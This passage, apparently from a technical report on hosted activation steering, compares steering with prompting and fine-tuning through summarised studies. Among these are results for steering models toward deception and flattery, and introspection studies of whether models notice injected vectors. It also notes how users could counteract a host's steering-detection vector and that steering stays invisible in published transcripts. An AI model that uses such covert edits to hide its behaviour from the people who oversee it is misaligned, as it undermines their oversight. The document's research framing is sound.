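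AxBench mostly tests whether a model will bring up a topic, and Yang and colleagues drew their concepts from the same Neuronpedia list. Steering may do better on other kinds of behaviour. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, from using double spaces to speaking as Marie Curie. They built a difference vector for each behaviour from 200 examples and added it at layer 15. They also prompted the same model to play the role, for comparison. GPT-4.1 rated how well the answers showed each trait, from 0 to 100.

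| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception or flattery | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for style and formatting varied widely. Steering was good at producing double spacing but often worse than a prompt at making the model write in capitals.

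The trait scores don't measure the quality of the answers. Averaged over all behaviours, steered answers scored 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while prompted answers scored around 80 and 88. Even where steering matched prompting on the trait, the user generally got a worse answer. Steering also raised the score for hallucination, or making things up, more than 60 points above prompting. Some of that difference could come from the drop in quality, since a model that no longer responds to the question may well produce false statements.

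The order of the categories is also uncertain. In the same study's tests of different steering strengths, stock characters and style cues peaked highest, and personality and misaligned behaviour peaked lower. This conflicts with the table, and Bas and Novak do not explain the difference. Public figures came last in both the table and these tests. The researchers also found that the gap between the positive and negative examples did not predict how well a vector would steer (correlation −0.045), so users have to test each vector.

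More recent work gives some support to the idea that steering works better for changing a model's general manner than its choice of topic. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (October 2026) presents a method that beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models studied, though prompting still came first on AxBench. If the pattern holds, steering can change a model's tone or honesty more than its weak AxBench results suggest, and those changes may matter more to someone deciding who should have access.

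### What strong steering costs

An answer can score highly even when strong steering has made it inaccurate. In the pirate test on Llama 3.3 70B, Goodfire asked Claude to grade answers on coherence and pirate style but not accuracy, so Claude gave a high rating even to the answer with no correct facts. Goodfire suggested rating accuracy separately and said it did not know how steering damages a model's recall of facts.

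AxBench's ratings also don't measure whether an answer is true, so a fluent, relevant answer full of errors can get full marks. Yang and colleagues partly address this by giving the steered models standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) used such tests on Claude 3 Sonnet, steering it with 29 features related to social bias and politics at strengths from −20 to 20. The researchers measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. Accuracy stayed close to normal for all 29 features between −5 and 5, and fell sharply beyond that range. A test on biomedical questions gave a similar range.

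The shared range makes it easier for a host to set a limit, but it may not apply to other models. Louapre's best strength was less than twice the highest value his feature had reached in the SAE's training data, whereas Anthropic had used up to ten times the maximum for its Golden Gate Bridge feature. He could not explain why so much stronger steering worked on Claude.

*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) gives an example of what happens outside the range. The model had to complete a sentence that began "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it gave several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". With a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" set to 5, it gave one ending and explained why people often call nurses "she". At 12, it wrote about the shortage of men in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence.

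Inside the safe range, features often affected more than their labels suggested. Turning up "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the model's score for gender bias by 10%, the opposite of what the label might lead a user to expect, and raised its score for age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views made the model choose anti-abortion answers 50% more often. It also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs increased them by only 3.9%. (These appear to be percentage points, since Anthropic describes a fall from 25% to almost zero as a 25% decrease.)

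Some features had more useful effects. Steering with a feature for considering multiple perspectives, at a strength of 5, reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without lowering accuracy on the bias test. But the researchers concluded that feature steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

Prompts had side effects in the same experiment. When Durmus and colleagues told the model to take a generally anti-abortion view, it chose anti-immigration answers 51% of the time, compared with 16% when they told it to support abortion rights. The same two prompts moved anti-abortion answers from 13% to 83%, a bigger change than the strongest abortion-related feature produced. The researchers tried only five prompts on each topic, so these results do not settle whether steering or prompting is more precise, but they do mean that side effects alone cannot justify treating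 steering as more dangerous.

### Models that recover in the middle of an answer

A steered model sometimes returns to the question it was asked while the steering is still on. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) call this endogenous steering resistance, where "endogenous" means that nothing outside the model prompts the correction. They asked five models to explain everyday and academic subjects and steered each answer towards something unrelated. In one test, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probabilities while turning up a feature for body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability, with a stray reference to a law of optics.

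The researchers set the strength for each feature so that the first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100, then counted how often the model openly started again. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 answers, and in 3.8% of all answers its last attempt was better than its first. That rate was below 1% in four smaller models. Steering the 70B model with difference vectors produced almost the same rate, 3.6%, so the behaviour does not depend on SAE features. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials.

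Off-topic text alone can prompt a model to correct itself, so the steered model may not be detecting the steering. When McKenzie and colleagues copied the beginnings of off-topic answers into an unsteered model, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model had. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering, so continued steering makes recovery harder.

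The researchers compared how well steered answers stayed on topic after different openings. The score was 8.7 with no opening text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage from an unsteered run, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Having on-topic text to continue from explains about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction might explain the rest, or the model might partly counteract the steering internally.

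This resistance is a small obstacle for a user who wants to steer a model. More than 96% of the steered answers from Llama 3.3 70B showed no successful self-correction. McKenzie and colleagues also used Ember's contrastive search to find 26 features associated with self-correction, and setting them to zero cut the rate of successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%. A host could try to strengthen the resistance, but adding an instruction to stop and get back on track raised the rate only to 14.8%.

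The researchers counted only cases where the model openly restarted its answer, so they could have missed recoveries that were less obvious. They also steered towards irrelevant subjects and left harmful content for later work, so hosts have no evidence yet that a model would resist steering towards harmful content, which worries them most. Resistance could also interfere with steering that a host uses to make answers safer.

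### Can steering add new knowledge?

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's dispositions but is poor at injecting knowledge. Their main evidence is the poor result for public figures. But the same Llama model scored 89.1 when they told it whom to imitate, so it already knew enough about these people to imitate them. The experiment shows that a single vector at layer 15 was bad at bringing out this stored knowledge, but it doesn't test whether steering could give the model a fact it had never learned.

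A direct test would use a fact absent from the training data, such as the price of a product launched last week. Catalogue steering would be unlikely to pass, because the SAE learns its features from the model's existing activations. A feature might stand for prices or for the type of product, but not for that product's price. The feature settings are also limited to 210 bits, which could hold at most 26 characters at eight bits each, and only if the later layers could decode the settings as text. Catalogue steering can change how a model uses what it knows, but it cannot supply a document's worth of new facts.

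A free vector is large enough to encode a new fact, since its 131,000 bits could hold about 16,000 characters, or several pages of text. A user could compute the vector from passages that state the fact, or train it by gradient descent until the model gave the right answer. The experiments on topics, traits and public figures do not show whether the later layers could use such a vector to answer a range of questions correctly.

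Hosted steering services accept a prompt along with the steering settings, so a user can put new facts in the prompt and use steering to change how the model responds to them. *Steer Like the LLM* reports that combining steering with prompting consistently improved instruction-following over prompting alone, although answers from some models became less coherent. Comparing steering against prompting can therefore understate what access to steering gives a user.

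## Does steering work like a prompt?

Prompting and hosted steering both change a model's activations while leaving its weights alone, and their effects end with the request. When a user adds an instruction to a prompt, attention carries information from it to the tokens that follow, which changes their activations. A steering vector changes those activations directly.

### Prompts and steering as shifts in belief

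In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) proposed one formula for both activation steering and in-context learning, which means picking up a behaviour from examples in the prompt. They describe a model's behaviour by the probability it gives to a concept, such as a narcissistic persona, and call this probability the model's belief. Their formula uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the concept applies and the probability that it does not. A log-odds of zero means a probability of 50%.

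In Bayesian statistics, the log-odds after seeing some evidence equal the log-odds before it plus a term for the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues treat examples in the prompt as evidence and steering as a change in the starting point. With a for the steering strength and N for the number of examples, the formula is

log-odds = b + s·a + g·Nᵖ

The other four numbers come from fitting the formula to the model's answers. The starting belief is b, and s is the amount each unit of steering strength adds. The effect of the examples depends on g and on p, which lies between 0 and 1 and makes each example count for less than the one before.

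Suppose b is −4, s and g are both 1, and p is 0.5. With no steering and no examples, the probability is about 2%. Four examples add 2 to the log-odds and raise the probability to 12%. Steering at a strength of 2 has the same effect. Using both brings the log-odds to zero and the probability to 50%, which would take 16 examples without steering.

The formula predicts an S-shaped rise in the behaviour as examples accumulate, and another as steering gets stronger. It also predicts how many examples the model needs, at each steering strength, before the behaviour becomes more likely than not. Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas, including narcissism, psychopathy and a belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. They put up to 128 answered questions in the prompt and steered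 with difference vectors. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. For the number of examples needed to reach a 50% probability, the correlation was 0.97.

These predictions are accurate for a narrow kind of behaviour. The tests used concepts that either apply or do not, and vectors made by only one method. The formula holds only at steering strengths from −3 to 3 for some personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for others, and it describes average behaviour better than individual answers. In some other models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Three of the seven authors were affiliated with Goodfire, which was selling steering at the time.

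If the formula is roughly right, a host cannot safely judge steering by testing it separately from prompts. In the case above, the four examples and the steering each have little effect alone, but a user who combines them gets the behaviour half the time.

### Making steering imitate a prompt

A formula for answers gives little evidence of whether prompts and vectors do similar things inside the model. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte of Nokia Bell Labs measured what a prompt does to the activations. They gave the model an instruction, for example to flatter the user, and let it write an answer. Then they ran the same answer through the model without the instruction and subtracted those activations from the ones with the instruction. The difference at each token is the change the instruction made to the activations there.

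The prompt's push was strong at the ends of sentences and at points where the answer could become more or less flattering, and close to zero at many other tokens. Common steering methods apply the same push at every token. If a prompt's pushes at three tokens are 0.2, 3.1 and 0.3, a constant push with the same average is 1.2 at each, which is too weak at the second token and too strong at the other two.

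Heyman and Vandeputte therefore let the strength depend on the activation:

x → x + a·r(x)·v, where r(x) = max(0, w·x + k)

Here w·x is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. If that sum plus k is negative, the edit does nothing at that token. Training sets w, k and the steering vector v to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. It uses only answers in which the prompt worked. A-PSR, the method that beat prompting on AxBench, makes this kind of edit at every layer.

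Steering can imitate a prompt very closely. In a test of flattery on Llama 3.2 3B, A-PSR's activations from layer 10 onwards were closer to the original prompt's than those from other prompts asking for flattery were. Constant steering at one layer looked least like a prompt at that layer, and later layers partly corrected the mismatch.

More faithful steering also worked better. The researchers compared methods on three traits, including flattery, after adjusting steering strength so that steered answers were as coherent as prompted ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary difference vector scored 30.2 out of 100 for the trait, prompting scored 95.7 and A-PSR scored 96.4. Bas and Novak reported higher steering scores on the same model, but with much less coherent answers.

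The results were more mixed on IFEval, a benchmark that checks whether answers follow formatting instructions. The table gives the percentage of instructions followed. The steering figures are from whichever steering method did best on each model, which slightly favors steering.

| Model | Prompt alone | Best steering alone | Best steering with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 72.5 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
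| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8 | 68.7 | 87.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 69.2 | 85.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7 | 71.9 | 93.1 |

Prompting did better on two of the four models, by a wide margin on Gemma 2 9B. Five of the 12 types of instruction contain a detail such as the number of sections to write. A prompt can specify that number, but a single steering direction for "divide the answer into sections" can't. When the researchers left out those five types, a version of A-PSR beat prompting on three of the four models. Some other instructions also seemed too complex to reproduce with edits along one direction per layer.

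### Steering only the first few tokens

An instruction usually comes before the answer, whereas ordinary steering continues throughout it. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested whether steering also works when applied only at the start. Their method, prefix steering, adds a vector at the last token of the prompt, sometimes continues for the next few tokens, and then stops.

Changing an existing token can have the same effect as adding one, because attention takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. Suppose two tokens each have a weight of 1 and carry the values 2 and 4, so the average is 3. Adding a prompt token with a weight of 2 and a value of 10 changes the average to (2 + 4 + 20) / 4 = 6.5. Changing the second token's weight to 3 and its value to 8 instead gives (2 + 24) / 4, which is also 6.5, because the altered token contributes as much as the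 original second token and the added token combined.

Zhu and Zhu proved that, under certain conditions, some steering vector achieves this match exactly for one attention head, the unit that computes one such average. The proof assumes that the surrounding activations stay fixed, but in a real model they change as it writes. The match also gets worse as the activation doing the reading moves away from the one used to build the vector. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, a prompt's effect was generally harder to match when the prompt was longer or when the researchers steered more tokens. The proof therefore supports a local resemblance between steering and prompting, but does not show that they are interchangeable.

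The behavioural tests used ordinary difference vectors and a second steering method on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, expressing positive sentiment, being polite, and giving the final answer to a mathematics problem in each of two formats. Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, and usually reduced accuracy on general knowledge or mathematics less. Steering five tokens generally gave more control than steering one, but preserved less accuracy.

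The effect could last well beyond the steered tokens. In the mathematics tasks, the model could write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning and answer, and steering at the start still influenced the format of the last line. Zhu and Zhu do not know how this happens. The vector might leave a lasting change in the activations, or it might change the first few words, which then influence everything after them. In one example, the steered model began with "Sorry" and then refused without further steering.

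Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer in a box. Steering gave stronger control over refusals and over writing the answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that these models tend to box mathematical answers, so a prompt for plain text has to override that tendency. Steering may be most useful to users when, as here, the model tends not to follow the written instruction.

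### Activations that no prompt produces

Even when steering and prompting lead to similar answers, the activations behind them almost never match exactly. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves this under standard assumptions about how developers build and train transformers. A model accepts a limited number of tokens, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and each prompt produces particular activations. If activations can take any value on a continuous scale, the ones that prompts produce are isolated points. The probability that adding a steering vector to one of these points gives another is zero.

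The result covers random vectors and difference vectors. An adversary could choose a vector that makes the activations at one token match those of another prompt, but the proof shows that the activations at the next token would almost certainly differ.

Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts on three models with about a billion weights or fewer. Their program tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position, kept the one that reproduced the activation, and moved on to the next position. It recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations, but failed at the first token every time with steered ones. The nearest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, and running the model on that prompt gave unsteered behaviour.

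Mishra and colleagues then tried prompts containing up to 64 example answers from the steered model. With 32 or more examples, the model often behaved much as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. They present this as evidence against treating steering and in-context learning as equivalent, and they single out the belief account. This is a fair objection to a claim about mechanism, but it does not refute the formula, which predicts how often a model gives a certain answer and could be right even if the activations differ.

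The proof also doesn't measure how far steered activations are from those of the nearest prompt. It applies even to a steering strength of one millionth, which would rarely change a single word of the output. Almost certainly, no prompt can exactly reproduce A-PSR's activations, yet they were closer to a prompt's activations than the activations of other prompts with the same meaning were.

The proof also does not cover the limited precision with which real computers store activations, but Mishra and colleagues got similar search results on a model with heavily rounded numbers. A rough count gives some further support. By the earlier calculation, a 1,000-token prompt holds about 17,000 bits and one activation of 8,192 numbers holds about 131,000, so most possible activations could not correspond to any prompt of that length. But beyond about 7,700 tokens, there are more possible prompts than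 activations, so counting alone can no longer rule out a match.

Testing a model with millions of prompts still does not test the activations that steering can create, so a host cannot rely on prompt tests to cover steering. Mishra and colleagues also argue that bad behaviour produced by steering does not prove that a user could get the same behaviour with text. They recommend reporting the two kinds of test separately.

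### Does later text weaken the effect?

A prompt's influence could fade as a conversation grows, because the prompt becomes a smaller share of the context. A 50-token instruction is half of a 100-token context but only 1% of a 5,000-token one. Its influence probably falls much less than that, because models do not spread attention evenly and training teaches them to keep following instructions. Steering at every token avoids the problem because the host keeps adding the vector, however long the text becomes.

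Text in the conversation can still counteract steering. Bigelow and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B away from a persona while the prompt contained examples of it. The model needed more examples before it adopted the persona, but with many examples it nearly always did, whatever the steering strength. With the numbers used earlier, steering at a strength of −2 would raise the number of examples needed for a 50% probability of adopting the persona from 16 to 36.

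Continuous steering is also harder to override than a prompt, because a later message can tell the model to ignore an earlier instruction but can't stop the host from adding a vector. This helps a developer protect an application, but it is a drawback if the steering is harmful. Prefix steering is somewhat easier to override, since later text can compete with its effect as it can with a prompt's.

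### What a reader and the model can see

A complete record of the text given to a model includes any instructions that influenced its answer, but it does not show steering. If a user steers a model towards flattery and publishes the conversation, readers see an ordinary question and an unusually flattering answer. They would also need the steering settings to know why the answer was so flattering.

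Steering doesn't appear in the model's input either. The model can quote an instruction or point out that two instructions conflict, but a steering vector adds no words for it to refer to. It could report the steering only if the change in its activations influenced what it said about itself. The self-corrections described earlier could have been reactions either to the steering or to the model's own off-topic text.

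*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a test that separates the two. Lindsey told Claude models that researchers could inject thoughts into their activations and asked whether they detected one. On some trials, he added a vector for a word such as "dust" or "poetry". An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported the injection before mentioning the word, and named the concept correctly. The report had to come first so that the model could not simply infer the injection from its own text.

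Even at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 successfully reported injections only about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one. Sometimes the steering was obvious in the model's denial. When steered with a vector for "ocean", it answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

The explanation in the prompt made a large difference. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just two of the steered model's 50 answers seemed to identify the concept. Users of a steering service have no reason to give the model such an explanation, so its ordinary answers would be a poor way to detect steering.

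Steering can also mislead a model about its own words. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation. Asked about it, Claude said it was an accident. But when he also added a vector for "bread" to the activations before that word, Claude accepted the word as intentional. A model's statement that it meant to say something is therefore weak evidence that nobody steered it.

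### How reliable is detection?

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on open models with 500 concepts. The table compares its results with those from other studies. The figure for Claude is stricter than the others because it counts only answers that also named the concept.

| Model | Injections reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20%, with the concept named correctly | 0 in 100 trials |
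| Gemma 3 27B before chat training | About 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B after chat training | About 39% | 0% |
| Models fine-tuned to detect steering | Up to 95.5% | 0% |

The two Gemma models reported about the same share of injections, but the untrained one reported them just as often when there were none, so its reports couldn't show whether an injection had occurred. Tests on a different model, OLMo 3.1 32B, suggested that the difference came from training on pairs of better and worse answers.

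Sceptics have suggested that steering simply makes a model more likely to say yes, which may inflate some results but does not explain all of them. According to Macar and colleagues, Godet found in 2025 that steering Mistral 22B pushed it towards yes by a similar amount on unrelated questions, such as whether 1 + 1 = 3. Lindsey found no such effect on Opus 4.1, and a later experiment by Godet got better-than-chance detection without yes-or-no answers. Macar and colleagues also argue that if a vector worked only by pushing the model towards yes, reversing it should push the model towards no. But among pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an injection in both directions 23.3% of the time.

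A model can also detect that something is wrong without identifying what. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts on two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The models could detect that a concept had been injected but often made up which one it was. Some researchers regard this as ordinary anomaly detection rather than introspection, while *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that detecting an internal change can count as introspection if the report depends on that change in the right way. A host that only wanted a warning that something was wrong would not need to settle this dispute.

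Models seem able to detect more steering than they normally report. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector and added it to Gemma's activations at every token. On concepts left out of the training, Gemma's detection rate rose by about 75 percentage points, still with no false alarms. A host might add a similar vector to make a model better at reporting other steering, although a user with a free-vector interface could try to counteract it.

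Being able to detect steering does not make a model resist it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models with 7 to 70 billion weights to report steering, which produced the 95.5% result above. After this training, steering changed the models' answers on a test of factual questions more often, by 4 to 25 percentage points. The training also made a model more willing to comply with harmful requests without steering. The models detected new kinds of vector mainly when these pointed in a similar direction to the training vectors, so they might not report a vector that points in a different direction.

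## Does steering work like fine-tuning?

Adding a fixed vector at every token does exactly what a small change to the weights would do. The last step of a layer multiplies some numbers m by a matrix of weights W and adds the result to the residual stream. In many networks this step also adds a bias, a list of numbers that is the same for every input. With b for the bias, the layer turns x into

x + W·m + b

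If the host then steers at this layer, the result is

x + W·m + b + a·v = x + W·m + (b + a·v)

The part in brackets is a new bias. A developer could store b + a·v in the model instead of b, stop steering, and get the same probabilities for every text. In the toy model, steering towards pirate talk at a strength of 2 added (2, 0, 4) to the activation, and a bias of (2, 0, 4) would do the same. Llama 3 has no bias at this step, which is equivalent to a bias of all zeros, so a developer could add one.

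A saved setting that turns up several features at one layer is also a single bias, because the host can add the scaled directions together before applying them. In Llama 3.3 70B that bias has 8,192 numbers, or one for every 8.5 million weights in the model. A user who sends the same settings with each request gets the behaviour of a model with this small edit, although the host can remove the edit at any time.

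### Where the equivalence breaks down

A bias adds the same vector at every token, so it cannot reproduce steering that changes from token to token. Prefix steering applies only to the first few tokens of an answer, and conditional steering adds a·d only at tokens where the watched feature is strong. Clamping varies the amount added. In the earlier example, holding the pirate feature at 2 meant adding 1.5·d at one token and subtracting 1·d at another.

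Clamping does resemble a somewhat larger weight edit. In a common design for SAEs, the encoder computes a feature's value as f = max(0, w·x + k), the same formula that A-PSR uses for its changing strength. While the feature is active, clamping it to c therefore comes to

x → x + (c − k)·d − (w·x)·d

Here (c − k)·d is a constant, like a bias. The last term moves the activation along d by an amount that depends on a single number, w·x. A rank-one LoRA makes the same kind of change. LoRA leaves a weight matrix as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A. At rank one, B is a single column and A a single row, so the output changes by (A·x)·B, which is in effect a steering vector B whose strength depends on the token. The match with clamping is not exact, because a clamp adds c·d wherever the feature is inactive, while LoRA uses the same formula whether or not the feature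 is active.

Most fine-tuning also has effects that vary with the token. Suppose a layer multiplies a single number by a weight of 2, and fine-tuning raises the weight to 2.2. An input of 1 then gives 2.2 instead of 2, and an input of 3 gives 6.6 instead of 6. Steering could match this by adding 0.1 to the first input and 0.3 to the second, but no fixed addition works for both.

In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied how well steering can match fine-tuning when the push can differ for each token. They compared a small change to the activation entering a feed-forward network with small changes to the network's three weight matrices. The effects on the output had the same form, except for one term that came from changing the last matrix. Steering after the network instead of before it can supply that term, and steering after the whole layer can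 also cover changes to attention.

The steering method built on this analysis came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, averaged over tasks and models, while training only 0.04% as many numbers. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is still 3.2 million numbers, and the method computes each push from the activation it changes. The result is good evidence that input-dependent steering can replace fine-tuning on such tasks, but not that a fixed vector can.

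Even input-dependent steering cannot express every change. A layer's output is the sum of x, which it passes on unchanged, and F(x), which it computes. Fine-tuning the layer changes F(x) but not x, while steering after the layer changes the sum. Suppose F(x) equals x for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, and the wanted output is 2x + F(x), which is 3 for an input of 1 and −2 for an input of −1. Fine-tuning that rescales F(x) can produce the 3, but the output for −1 stays at −1. Steering that multiplies the sum by 1.5 also produces the 3, but gives −1.5 instead of −2. Adila and colleagues found that training both kinds of change together beat either one alone by up to 3.8%, provided they kept the two from learning the same thing.

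### How many numbers does each method change?

A LoRA of rank r trains r(d + k) numbers for a matrix with d rows and k columns (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026, *How Low Can You Go*). The table applies this formula to an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, a size that occurs in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Change | Calculation | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steering vector at one layer | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Rank-one LoRA on one matrix | 1 × (8,192 + 8,192) | 16,384 |
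| Rank-16 LoRA on one matrix | 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) | 262,144 |
| Fixed steering vector at each of 80 layers | 80 × 8,192 | 655,360 |
| Retraining the whole matrix | 8,192 × 8,192 | 67,108,864 |

A steering vector is half the size of the smallest possible LoRA on this matrix. In practice the difference is much larger, because developers usually apply LoRA to many matrices at once. Even at rank one, such a LoRA has millions of numbers in a 7-billion-weight model.

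But a small edit can have a large effect. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 numbers and brought the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. Their method, TinyLoRA, prepares fixed random changes to weights throughout the model and trains only how strongly to apply them. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, almost the same as the 210 bits in a catalogue request with ten features.

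An access rule therefore could not rely on the size of an edit to measure its power. This does not mean that ten features could teach a model mathematics, since a catalogue's directions at one layer may be much less useful for that. The size of the update needed also depended on the training method. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is trained to make its successful attempts more likely. Training on worked examples took updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same score.

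### Vectors trained like a fine-tune

*ReFT* (2024), by several of the researchers who later built AxBench, introduced a way to train changes to activations much as developers train a LoRA. Its main method, LoReFT, learns a few directions and replaces the activation's values along them with new ones computed from the activation itself. This is like clamping several features at once to values that change with the text. LoReFT makes these changes only at a fixed number of tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt.

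On eight tests of common sense with LLaMA 7B, LoReFT averaged 80.2% and LoRA 74.7%, although LoReFT trained only about 4% as many parameters. On general instructions with Llama 2 7B, with GPT-4 as the judge, LoReFT's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 85.6% of the time, compared with 81.5% for LoRA and 80.9% for full fine-tuning. On arithmetic with LLaMA 7B, LoRA scored higher, at 46.9% to LoReFT's 42.6%. The researchers suggested that LoReFT's changes to the prompt's activations lose influence as the model writes out a long calculation. They took LoRA's scores from earlier papers, so differences in tuning may account for some of the gaps.

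In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) tested a method much closer to plain steering. They trained one fixed vector for each layer, applied it at every token and left the original weights unchanged, so the result was a set of biases. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors held about 131,000 numbers in total. The researchers trained them by reinforcement learning on GSM8K or on MATH, a harder set of problems, and compared them with LoRA and full fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved by models trained on the same kind of problem, averaged over eight attempts.

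| Model and test | Before training | One vector per layer | LoRA, rank 4 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B, GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B, MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
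| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

The vectors scored 5 to 7 points below full fine-tuning in five of the eight cases. They matched or nearly matched it on the Instruct model, and beat it on MATH with the smallest general model. Sinii and colleagues write that LoRA fully closed most of the remaining gaps, but it still trailed full fine-tuning by 1 to 3 points in those five cases.

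The very low starting scores may understate the model's ability, because an answer counted as correct only if the model put it in a box. A model that goes from 0.6% to 74% after such a small change could probably do most of the arithmetic already. Much of what it learned may have been to work step by step and box its answer. The researchers similarly conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens reasoning skills a model already has, but they partly assume this by taking for granted that a steering vector can only amplify existing features. They tested only mathematics and a narrow range of training settings, and they warn that other tasks may need more capacity than vectors offer.

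*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, found smaller gaps. On average across six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 42.9 with a vector at every layer and 43.8 after full fine-tuning, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 25.8 and 26.4. Vectors at a single layer did less well, reaching about 40 at best on the Qwen model. Ember's users could steer at only one layer, so they would have faced a similar limit even if they could have added a trained vector.

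Users can get some of these gains more simply, by changing the sampling controls. Before training, the Llama model scored 11.7 when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, but 21.5 when it always chose the most likely token. The trained models also sampled their tokens, so much of their improvement may have come from more consistent choices.

The main effect of a vector trained at the last layer of the Qwen model was to make the model begin its answer with "To". When the researchers instead added "To" to the end of each prompt, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the gain from the vector. In this case, a trained vector, a weight edit and a one-word prompt had nearly the same effect. Vectors at earlier layers worked in other ways, and the researchers could not fully explain those in the middle layers, which were often among the most effective.

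### Fine-tunes that act like a vector

Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes unintentionally produces something close to a steering vector. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied models that draw conclusions their training examples never state. For instance, a model trained to pick the risky option in many situations may later describe itself as a risk-taker. In two other tasks, models trained on a city's distances from other cities learned to name that city, and models trained on a function's outputs learned to describe the function.

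Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with a rank-64 LoRA at one layer, which could push activations in up to 64 independent directions. They recorded the LoRA's pushes at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage. Almost all 40 lay along the same line. The measurement did not compare the pushes' lengths or distinguish between opposite directions along that line, so it does not show that the push was constant.

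When the researchers extracted this direction and used it as a steering vector on the function task, it did about as well as the LoRA at early layers, though less consistently. Vectors they trained directly matched or beat the LoRA on all three tasks. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) uses the same method and also reports recovering fine-tuned behaviour with a single vector.

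These vectors were not quite biases, which apply at every token. Wang and colleagues added the vector only at the last token before the answer on the risk task, and only at the code name that stood for the city or function on the other tasks. The study also covers just a few tasks in which training pushes the model towards one general idea, such as caution. A fine-tune that teaches hundreds of separate facts might look very different.

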